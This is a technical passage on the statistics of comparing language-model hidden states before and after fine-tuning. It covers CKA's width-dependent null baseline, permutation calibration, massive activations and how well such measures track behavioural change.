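*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that representations with nothing in common still get a CKA above zero on average. This null baseline grows with the ratio of width to the number of prompts. We can derive a rough value from two tables $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, filled with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions.

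The numerator of linear CKA equals the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top Y$, which has $d^2$ entries. Each entry is a sum of $n$ independent products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages $n$, and the numerator is about $nd^2$. The denominator contains the same kind of sum for $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ squares and comes to about $n$, so together they contribute $n^2d$ after squaring. The other entries behave like those in the numerator and contribute about $nd^2$. This makes $nd(n+d)$ in total, so

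$$\text{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use an approximation that differs only by an extra 1 in the denominator when the widths are equal. For the 290 prompts that Billa used, the formula gives these values:

| Width | Null baseline with 290 prompts | Prompts needed for a baseline of 0.05 |
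|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.73 | 14,592 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 19,456 |
| 2,048 | 0.88 | 38,912 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | 77,824 |

In a space with very many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and have nearly the same length. The table of their inner products is therefore almost the same for any set of such vectors, with one large value repeated along the diagonal and small values elsewhere. CKA compares two of these tables, so it gives a high score even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

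Murphy and colleagues saw the effect in real data when they compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity. They shuffled the recordings to match each picture with the response to a different one, which should have destroyed any similarity. CKA fell only slightly with brain scans (fMRI) and didn't fall at all with magnetic recordings (MEG).

A base model and its fine-tuned version are closely related, of course, but the inflation doesn't disappear when two representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues consider tables that share part of their content, with a true CKA of $\rho^2$. They prove that for a fixed number of prompts the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever $\rho^2$ is. Counting entries as before gives a rough value at finite width:

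$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{n\rho^2+d}{n+d},\qquad 1-\text{CKA}\approx\frac{n}{n+d}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

With 290 prompts and a true CKA of 0.5, the measured CKA is 0.86 at width 768 and 0.97 at width 4,096, which are the two scores from the start of this section. If we measure change as $1-\text{CKA}$, the larger model appears to have changed about a quarter as much as the smaller one, although the true change is the same in both.

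Baselines differ between measures. If two models are unrelated, the average share of a prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours that appears in both models' lists is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ prompts, whatever the models' widths. With 10 neighbours and 290 prompts, that is 3.5%. RSA also stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations with unrelated data. However, similarity scores based on Procrustes distance rose with width, as CKA did. If all the vectors in each table are equally long and nearly perpendicular to one another, a rotation can move one set almost exactly onto the other.

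### Effective dimension

Real hidden states are far from isotropic. If they varied about equally in all directions, the formula predicts that even unrelated representations would have a CKA of 0.94 for Laubrock's 238 texts and roughly 4,000 coordinates. Yet some of Laubrock's scores between base and post-trained versions of the same model were as low as 0.44.

What matters is the effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of the variance. A common way to count them is the participation ratio

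$$\text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If 20 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it is 20. For the long, thin box in the previous section, with variances of 10,000, 1 and 1, it is 1.0004.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact baseline in these terms. The average CKA over all ways of shuffling the prompts of one model is

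$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

where both participation ratios come from the measured hidden states. For isotropic data the measured ratio is about $nd/(n+d)$, which leads back to the earlier formula. With 290 prompts, participation ratios of 20 in a small model and its fine-tuned version would give a baseline of 0.07, and ratios of 60 in a larger pair would give 0.21. The inflation would still favour the larger model, but by much less than 0.73 against 0.93 suggests.

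The baseline grows at different rates in different model families. Gröger and colleagues ran 1,024 images through two families of vision models whose members differed only in width. The threshold for a CKA score to count as above chance rose with width, with a correlation of 0.88. Shi and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images. In the Pythia family, the threshold rose by only 0.0063 per doubling of parameters, or about 0.04 from 70 million to 6.9 billion. In three other families, the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. Width alone doesn't predict the baseline, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

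CKA can be insensitive to some changes even when its baseline is low. The box has a baseline of only 0.14 with eight prompts, yet reshuffling its third coordinate barely changed the CKA score.

### Layers and maxima

Researchers who compare two separate networks often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Deeper networks have more pairs, so their highest score tends to be greater even if the networks are unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for two 12-layer models (144 pairs) and 3.2 for two 32-layer models (1,024 pairs). The real difference is smaller because scores from neighbouring layers are correlated. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect by using random tables in place of layers, and found that the highest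 CKA was clearly greater with 128 layers per model than with 2.

Each layer of a fine-tuned model can be compared with the same layer of the original, which avoids most of the difficulty of matching layers. But the number of layers can still bias the score if a researcher reports only the layer that changed most. The maximum of 32 noisy distances tends to be higher than the maximum of 12, so a 32-layer model will tend to look more changed than a 12-layer one even if fine-tuning affected their layers equally. Summing the distances also gives deeper models higher scores, while averaging them avoids this bias.

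Matching layers by relative depth assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of a network's layers, however deep the network is. Some stages may take a fixed number of layers instead. If the first stage always took four layers, it would end at a relative depth of 0.33 in a 12-layer model and 0.13 in a 32-layer one, and a comparison at 0.25 would match layers with different functions. Comparisons near the top of the network are particularly sensitive to such mismatches because the final layer alone accounted for much of the change that Billa measured. A relative depth of about 0.9 is one layer below the top in a 12-layer model and three layers below it in a 32-layer model.

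Using relative depth also affects slopes. If every layer added the same amount of change, the change per unit of relative depth would be 2.7 times as large in a 32-layer model as in a 12-layer one. So when models differ in depth, a slope like Billa's needs a per-layer figure alongside it.

Width and depth usually grow together within a model family, so a trend with size could come from either. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are a useful exception because both have 24 layers, but the 1.4B model is twice as wide.

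### Units and massive activations

Centroid distance, PCA shift and unnormalised Procrustes distance depend on the scale of the hidden states, which is partly arbitrary. Most current transformers normalise a hidden state before passing it to each component. If the initial token vectors and everything the layers add to them were multiplied by 10, the normalisation would cancel the change and the model would produce the same text, but every distance between hidden states would be 10 times larger.

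*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. A model's output depends on the product of the final hidden state $h$ and an output matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and adjusting $W$ to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The lengths of hidden states and the angles between them therefore depend on which of many equivalent versions of the model training produced. The paper's algebra leaves out the normalisation before the output. In real models this normalisation limits the choice of $A$, but the overall scale can still change. A model can be compared with a fine-tuned version of itself without serious difficulty, because the fine-tuned version inherits its units. But a shift of 5 in one model and a shift of 10 in another can't be ranked without further information.

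Euclidean distances between hidden states grow with width, even when the coordinates have the same typical size. If fine-tuning moves every coordinate by 0.1, a hidden state of width $d$ moves by $0.1\sqrt{d}$, which is 2.8 at width 768 and 6.4 at width 4,096.

A few coordinates also have extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that some values in hidden states can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in just two of the 4,096 coordinates (1415 and 2533), and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero severely harms performance, but replacing them with their average values does little damage. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in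 *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models of different sizes from four families. In each, a single input coordinate to one feed-forward part controlled whether massive activations appeared.

Very large coordinate values can dominate any raw distance. A 1% change in a coordinate of size 1,000 moves the hidden state by 10, which is farther than it would move if all 4,096 coordinates changed by 0.1. Differences in these large values may partly explain why Xu and colleagues measured a much larger PCA distance in Qwen3-14B than in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the same unlearning treatment.

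Pooling can worsen the effect of massive activations. Suppose the starting token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there. Averaging over tokens gives about 100 for a 10-token prompt and 50 for a 20-token prompt, so the first principal component could mostly reflect prompt length. Leaving the starting token out of the average removes this problem, but the first full stop in a prompt can have a massive activation too. If only some prompts end at that full stop, last-token pooling will separate them from the rest.

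Massive activations also make it harder to compare layers at the same relative depth. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they first appear in the feed-forward part of the first layer, and that the first few layers and the last two differ from the rest. The last two layers make up 17% of a 12-layer model but 6% of a 32-layer one, so a layer at a given relative depth can be one of these unusual layers in a small model but not in a large one.

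### The same recipe is not the same dose

Fine-tuning can change the hidden states of models of different sizes by different amounts, even with the same learning rate and number of steps. The learning rate sets how far individual weights move, but the effect on a hidden state also depends on how many weights contribute to each coordinate.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, studied how to scale training so that a network's representations change by a meaningful amount at every width. Their condition uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the weights and each update to them should both satisfy

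$$\|W\|_2\sim\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_2\sim\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}}$$

The square roots come from the lengths of the vectors. If a typical coordinate has size 1, an input vector has length $\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ and the output should have length $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}}$, so the matrix has to stretch the input by $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. The same ratio applies to the update if we want it to change each output coordinate by a similar amount at every width. For a square matrix, the ratio is 1 whether the width is 768 or 4,096.

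Using the same learning rate for models of different widths generally breaks this rule. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. Each output coordinate is a sum of $d$ products of a weight and an input, where $d$ is the model's width. If the weight changes all push the sum in the same direction, it changes by about $\eta d$. With a learning rate of 0.00001, each coordinate then changes by about 0.008 per step at width 768 and 0.041 at width 4,096. The wider model would need a learning rate of about 0.000002 to match the narrower model's change per step.

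This fivefold difference is close to a worst case, because the changes align less well for inputs unlike those that produced the gradient, and updates from many steps can partly cancel. Yang and colleagues studied training in general, not short fine-tuning runs that start from pretrained weights. The condition is therefore more useful as a warning against using the same learning rate for every model size than as an exact conversion between sizes.

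Holding the size of the update constant instead of the learning rate doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues contrast their rule with common heuristics based on the size of individual entries or on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. A $d\times d$ matrix with a spectral norm of 1 can have a Frobenius norm from 1, if it acts in only one direction, to $\sqrt{d}$, if it acts equally in all of them. Weight matrices tend to be nearer the upper end and single updates nearer the lower. Billa's updates, with a relative size of one part in a thousand, evened out the movement between layers of one model. If that size is measured by the Frobenius norm, the same fraction would allow an update in a wider model to stretch its inputs more.

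### Correcting for chance similarity

The simplest remedy for the width bias in CKA is to use debiased CKA instead. Most of the inflation comes from the diagonal of each table of inner products, which compares every prompt with itself. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the effect of centring. Shi and colleagues calculate that, at any width, its average over random shuffles is exactly 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.005 for 290 prompts. In Murphy and colleagues' brain data, it was about 0 for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly matched fMRI scans.

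Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero for unrelated data, but it can still be inaccurate when the data are related. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is too low when researchers record only a sample of the coordinates. If two identical representations each have an effective dimension of 200 and researchers independently sample 100 coordinates from each, debiased CKA will be about 0.33 instead of 1. This matters little when all of a layer's coordinates are available, as they are in open language models. But equalising the widths by keeping 768 random coordinates of the larger model would introduce this bias, so it isn't a sound way to compare the models.

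Gröger and colleagues designed a more general remedy, permutation calibration, for use with any similarity score. For one layer of a base model and its fine-tuned version, it works as follows.

1. Compute the score $s$ with the prompts correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of the fine-tuned model's table, so that each prompt is paired with the hidden state of another, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times with different shuffles.
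3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:
$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This gives a p-value.

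In the example with a true CKA of 0.5, the raw scores were 0.86 at width 768 and 0.97 at width 4,096, and the baselines were 0.73 and 0.93. If we use the baselines as thresholds, which is slightly generous, the calibrated score is 0.5 at both widths. However, calibration also magnifies errors in the raw score. At width 4,096, raw scores range only from 0.93 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.15 after calibration, compared with 0.04 at width 768. The only real way to reduce this error is to use more prompts.

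The shuffles are valid only if the prompts are interchangeable. Prompts are not interchangeable when the set contains ten paraphrases of each question. For such sets, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that keep each group of paraphrases intact.

When the result is a maximum over layers, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers and recompute the maximum each time. They used this method to test the claim that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not clearly on the overall geometry.

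Shi and colleagues found a weakness in this argument. The threshold for a maximum depends mainly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which needn't be the layers with the highest real score. If that threshold grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum gave −0.88. At fixed layers, however, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families, and it barely changed the trend in debiased CKA. Since the layers of a model and its fine-tuned version already correspond, it is safer to calibrate each layer separately and not take a maximum.

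### Relative distances and matched training

The obvious way to correct distances in raw units is to divide them by a quantity in the same units, such as the average length of the original hidden states or the typical distance between the hidden states of two prompts. This cancels the overall scale and the growth with $\sqrt{d}$, but massive activations can distort the result. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and each moves by 0.1, the relative distance is 10%. If one coordinate instead has size 1,000 and doesn't move, the relative distance falls to 0.6%, although the change is almost the same.

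Clipping extreme values or dividing each coordinate by its own spread can limit the influence of such coordinates, but results may then depend on that choice. Shi and colleagues measured CKA between vision models and the BLOOMZ language models at the middle layers, after subtracting the chance level. When they clipped the hidden states and scaled them to unit length, similarity rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.70. When they scaled the states without clipping, the correlation was −1.00. A trend with size is much more convincing if it holds with and without the largest coordinates.

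The same fine-tuning recipe can train some models further than others. To correct for this, researchers can train each model until it reaches the same loss on held-out examples, or until it shows the new behaviour equally often, before comparing hidden states. This comparison measures how much the hidden states move while a model acquires a given behaviour, rather than how much a given recipe alters each model. The former is usually closer to what safety researchers want to know.

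Matching models on loss is also difficult because a larger model often starts with a lower loss and may need hardly any training to reach the target. Matching the reduction in loss isn't clearly fairer, since the same reduction can be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. Matching the change in output probabilities may be better. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small image network, that change predicted forgetting far better than the distance between hidden states did. Whichever quantity they match, researchers can avoid relying on a single stopping point by saving several checkpoints during training and plotting hidden-state change against that quantity.

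### A harmless fine-tune as the reference

Permutation calibration tests whether two representations are related at all, which is already known for a model and its fine-tuned version. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, which were trained on different kinds of data, and every pair passed the test at the 5% level. A model and its fine-tuned version will pass too, unless training has almost destroyed the model. Using no change at all as the reference is just as unhelpful, because any training changes the hidden states somewhat.

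The useful comparison is with fine-tuning that does not produce the behaviour of interest. For a study of emergent misalignment, this means training a second copy of each model on harmless data, with the same learning rate, number of steps, output length and chat format. Both copies are then compared with the base model on the same prompts. Here is an invented example:

| | Small model | Large model |
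|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance after harmful fine-tuning | 6 | 20 |
| Centroid distance after harmless fine-tuning | 2 | 16 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.25 |

Relative to training on harmless data, harmful training changed the small model more than the large one. The large model moved farther in raw distance, but most of that movement also happened with harmless data. Dividing the distance after harmful training by the distance after harmless training cancels the scale of the hidden states and can cancel much of the width bias. In the isotropic example, the factor $n/(n+d)$ shrinks $1-\text{CKA}$ equally for both copies of a model. If the true change is 0.5 after harmful training and 0.1 after harmless training, the ratio is 5 at either width.

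A poor choice of reference can produce almost any ratio. If the harmless data are very easy, the model learns little from them, and the effect of the harmful fine-tune looks large by comparison. Harmless data from an unfamiliar domain may move the hidden states more than the harmful data do. The closest match is usually the same questions with acceptable answers. Even then, the ratio measures only how far the hidden states move, and two fine-tunes can move them equally far in different directions.

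One harmless run per size is also not enough to tell a real difference from variation between runs. If the harmful run changed the model more than each of 19 harmless runs with different random seeds or data, the probability of this happening by luck would be 1 in 20. Doing 19 runs takes little compute for a model with 100 million parameters but a lot for one with 32 billion. With only three or four harmless runs, reporting the range of their scores is less misleading than reporting a p-value. A trend across a few model sizes can also be luck. If size had no effect, the scores from three sizes would still increase with size one time in six.

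## Tests of the measures on known changes

A measure of change is useful to safety researchers only if higher scores go with larger changes in what the model does. Researchers can test this by making changes that measurably affect performance and checking whether the scores rise with the size of the effect. They have deleted parts of representations, moved points by hand, added noise and fine-tuned one model with many random seeds. The scores track performance closely when the change is random noise, but much less closely when it comes from training.

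### Deleted components and different seeds

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a measure should respond to changes that affect a network's function and not to other changes. They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the inputs' positions correlate most, and takes a weighted average of the correlations.

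To test how the measures respond to damage, Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT, which has 768 coordinates, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They measured how much information was left by training a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a distance as noticeable if it exceeded the distance between two BERT models pretrained with different random seeds. CKA distance became noticeable only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance became noticeable at about 85% of components (70% accuracy) and PWCCA at about 55% (75% accuracy).

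PWCCA responded early, but it was also sensitive to the random seed. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of a model that differed only in its seed. If changing the seed alters a representation more than moving to any other layer does, the measure is not much use for finding changes that matter.

Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate network or layer in a set as a reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it was, and they reported the rank correlation between the two.

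| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

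Procrustes distance is close to the best measure in every row, which is why Ding and colleagues recommended it as a starting point. But the correlations fall much more from the top row to the bottom than they differ between measures. The first two rows involve drastic changes, such as reading a different layer or deleting most of a representation. The third is closer to practice. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, all fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in the fine-tuning seed. Their accuracy on misleading pairs, where the sentences share words but the second doesn't follow, ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures picked up some of this variation, even though the hidden states came from ordinary sentence pairs. In the last two rows, accuracy varied less and the correlations were close to zero.

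*ReSi* (2024) extends this kind of benchmark to 24 measures and six tests on language, vision and graph models. Some of its tests use networks deliberately trained under different conditions, so the correct answer is known in advance.

### Moving CKA while leaving function alone

CKA can also err in the other direction. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, asked what happens if one copies a set of hidden states and moves some of the copies a long way in a single direction. Let $f$ be the share of points that stay put (at most half) and $\mu_S$ their centroid, with the original data centred on the origin. As the distance moved grows, CKA between original and copy approaches

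$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\text{average of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula. It could be one that the next layer ignores completely, in which case the network's output would stay exactly the same.

The formula also covers a single outlier. Suppose the hidden states of 290 prompts have a participation ratio of 20, and one hidden state of typical length moves far away. As it moves farther, CKA falls towards $\sqrt{20}/289$, or about 0.015, although the other 289 hidden states are unchanged. A massive activation that appears on one prompt after fine-tuning could have a similar but smaller effect.

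Davari and colleagues moved some of an image classifier's hidden states in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, but one linear classifier still labelled both the original and the altered states with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to keep its outputs but produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers, such as the shape of a Christmas tree. Raising or lowering the linear CKA between all layers reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point, from 85.9% to about 85.4%.

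These are engineered cases, and Davari and colleagues say that such transformations may never arise in many applications. Still, they found that one manipulated network had achieved its high scores because training had moved the representations of a group of images from one class far away from the rest, a method they had not specified.

CKA is insensitive to deleted components and too sensitive to outliers because the direction with the largest variance controls the score. If both models share that direction, other differences have almost no effect on the score, but if only one model has it, the score drops sharply. A high or low CKA after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model's behaviour changed.

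Stitching is an alternative that tests function directly, by feeding one network's hidden states into another's later layers through a small trained map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) discusses image networks that rely on different visual cues and can still be stitched together successfully. Successful stitching therefore shows that the later layers can use the hidden states, but not that both networks use the same information.

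### Twenty-three base and instruct models

Ding's and Davari's experiments used small networks. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 pairs of released language models from 11 families, with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Nearly every pair consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Raju ran 200 prompts (facts, descriptions, instructions and small talk) through each model, averaged the final layer's hidden states over tokens and scaled the averages to unit length.

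The main score, a form of RSA, compares the cosine distances between all prompts in one model with those in the other. It is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. This RSA drift averaged 25.1%, against 12.9% for CKA drift, which is 1 minus debiased CKA. Raju concludes that the RSA score detects almost twice as much change. However, the two scores have different scales, and the RSA score is higher for almost any change. When Raju added random noise to 16 language models, the RSA score was 1.5 to 1.7 times the CKA score at every noise level. Most of the twofold gap therefore comes from the difference in scale. The Llama 3.2 models are an exception, with a ratio of about 5 that scale alone does not explain.

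Because debiased CKA and RSA both have a null baseline near zero, they are fairer than ordinary CKA for comparing sizes. Six families have more than one size:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | RSA drift (%) | CKA drift (%) | Procrustes drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 0.135, 0.36, 1.7 | 28.3, 41.6, 30.4 | 18.3, 24.5, 19.6 | 13.4, 17.5, 26.2 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.135, 0.36, 1.7 | 29.6, 30.5, 35.2 | 12.8, 19.1, 19.6 | 10.0, 14.1, 28.0 |
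| Qwen1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4 | 14.2, 21.1, 15.5 | 6.0, 7.2, 6.4 | 4.4, 15.1, 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 10.9, 13.0, 15.6 | 4.9, 5.0, 8.6 | 2.9, 22.3, 17.5 |
| BLOOM | 0.56, 1.1 | 35.5, 10.3 | 31.6, 8.6 | 23.1, 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 34.9, 33.1 | 6.7, 6.3 | 4.2, 13.8 |

RSA and CKA show no consistent trend in drift with model size. Drift rises with size in SmolLM2 and Qwen2, falls in BLOOM and barely changes in Llama 3.2. CKA drift averages 12.8% both for the 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and for the 12 larger pairs. Drift depends far more on model family than on size, presumably because each developer used its own data and training recipe.

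Procrustes drift, by contrast, averages 9.2% in the smaller group and 20.4% in the larger. The increase is abrupt. Procrustes drift is below CKA drift in every pair up to 1.1 billion parameters and above it in every pair from 1.5 billion. Width can't explain this, because Llama-3.2-1B, below the jump, has a width of 2,048, while Qwen2-1.5B, above it, has a width of only 1,536. The sudden change looks more like a difference in how the scores were computed, perhaps in numerical precision, than an effect of size.

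The drift figures may also reflect differences in prompt format, because Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one. If a base model had none, it read plain text while its instruct version read the same text inside special tokens. This mixes the effects of format and training, which Laubrock avoided. Families may differ in drift partly because some base models have a chat template and others don't.

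One of the 23 pairs involves no fine-tuning: Pythia-1B and a second Pythia-1B trained from scratch on a deduplicated version of the same data. This pair has the lowest CKA and Procrustes drift, 3.5% and 2.6%, and the second-lowest RSA drift, 10.6%. By these measures, two separately pretrained models resemble each other more than most base models resemble their own instruct versions. This result makes more sense for measures that compare only how the prompts are arranged than for measures of how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

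### Rotation cannot explain the difference

A pure rotation of the hidden states produces a drift of exactly 0 in both RSA and CKA, so rotation alone can't explain the higher RSA scores. The RSA scores are based on cosine distances, which depend only on the angles between hidden states, and a rotation leaves those angles unchanged. Raju nevertheless attributes the higher scores to rotation, arguing that CKA ignores rotations and so misses a reorganisation that Raju's stability method, Shesha, can detect.

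A different version of Shesha responds to rotation. It divides the coordinates of one model into two random halves, computes a distance table from each half and correlates the two tables, averaging over 30 divisions. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), a companion paper, Raju rotated a representation onto its own principal axes, and this split-half score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero while CKA stayed at 1. The paper also states that full tables of cosine distances don't change under rotation. Raju's software package, Shesha, has one function for the split-half score and a separate one for drift that uses all coordinates. The comparisons of model pairs used the drift formula.

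A better explanation is that rank correlation is sensitive to small differences between distances, while CKA depends almost entirely on the directions with the most variance. The reshuffled box described earlier showed the same pattern.

### Noise, quantisation and false alarms

To test whether accuracy falls as drift increases, Raju perturbed models by increasing amounts and measured how well a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative text. In 26 sentence-embedding models with added Gaussian noise, the rank correlation between drift and lost accuracy was 0.927 for RSA, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. In 15 language models, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903, respectively.

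These correlations are high but not very informative. More noise raises every drift score and lowers accuracy, so any quantity that grows with the noise will correlate with the drop in accuracy, including the noise level itself. The test shows that the scores rank models correctly when only the amount of noise varies, but not that they can rank two models that changed in different ways.

Raju also tried quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Quantising to 8 bits caused little drift and quantising to 4 bits caused more, but the paper gives two sets of figures. Its text reports RSA drift of 0.74% and 3.6%, while its table reports 2.1% and 6.2%. The LoRA perturbations appear to be random low-rank additions, since Raju describes setting their rank and scale but not training them. At rank 8, increasing the scale a hundredfold raised RSA drift from 0.1% to 44.1%. At a fixed scale,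 drift mostly rose with rank, from 0.2% at rank 1 to 15.3% at rank 64, but rank 4 gave more drift than rank 8.

Raju argues for the RSA score mainly on the grounds that it gives earlier warnings and fewer false alarms. With an alarm threshold of 5% drift, the RSA score crossed the threshold at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of the 26 embedding models and at the same level in the other seven. But the RSA score is on a larger scale, so we should expect it to cross a common threshold sooner.

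A false alarm means that a measure showed high drift although accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. According to the figure caption, Procrustes gave false alarms in 38.7% of the 124 cases where accuracy fell this little, and RSA in 6.5%. The paper's main text gives 44% and 7.3%. Procrustes's rate is about six times RSA's in both sets of figures, but the caption's are safer to quote because they come with a number of cases.

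The choice of threshold probably explains much of this ratio too. In the embedding models, Procrustes drift grew in proportion to the noise, from 1.5% at the lowest level to 15.4% at ten times that level. Over the same range, RSA drift grew from 0.1% to 5.4% and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Procrustes passes 5% while the model still works normally, but a threshold of 15% would have avoided that. A fairer comparison, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a damaged model scores higher than an undamaged one. On the LoRA perturbations, this was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. An alarm based on any of these scores needs a threshold specific to that measure, which could be set from harmless fine-tuning runs.

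### From random noise to fine-tuning

Random noise spreads over every direction, but fine-tuning may not, and this difference matters for all these measures. If noise moves a hidden state of width 4,096 by some distance, the movement along any one chosen direction is typically only 1/64 of that distance, because $\sqrt{4096}=64$. Fine-tuning could move the state the same distance entirely along that direction. If the direction governs refusal, fine-tuning would then affect refusal 64 times as much as the noise typically would.

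Raju's noise curve shows the problem with applying results from one kind of change to another. The instruct pairs had an average RSA drift of 25%, which in the embedding models corresponds to a loss of 3 to 4 points in classification accuracy. Instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour profoundly, and mostly on purpose, so it makes little sense to interpret its drift as that much damage. Raju ran the accuracy tests only on perturbed models, not on the instruct pairs.

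The other half of Raju's paper includes a result that failed to transfer. Raju tested whether the split-half score predicts how strongly a model reacts when one adds a sentiment direction to its embeddings. The correlation across models was 0.77 on sentences generated from a template but 0.10 on real film reviews. Raju's explanation is that sentiment dominated the artificial sentences but takes up only a small part of the space for natural ones, so a measure of the overall geometry captures little about it.

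The best evidence on real fine-tuning is Ding and colleagues' table, where the highest correlation was 0.57. Their test was hard, however, because the models differed only in random seed and most of the differences were small. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar weakness in weight-based measures in their small image network. The network sometimes forgot nothing after large weight changes and sometimes forgot after small ones.

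There is also evidence that a structured change can produce a good match between changes in representations and changes in behaviour. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares 17 language models under 20 different system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation. Models in which the prompts changed CKA through more of the layers also gave more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The ranking of models by depth of change was nearly the same for CKA thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99. But unlike fine-tuning, a system prompt changes the input and not the weights. The study also measured behaviour by overlap in wording, which can be high even when one answer complies with a request and the other refuses.

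### Where a model changes and where it does the task

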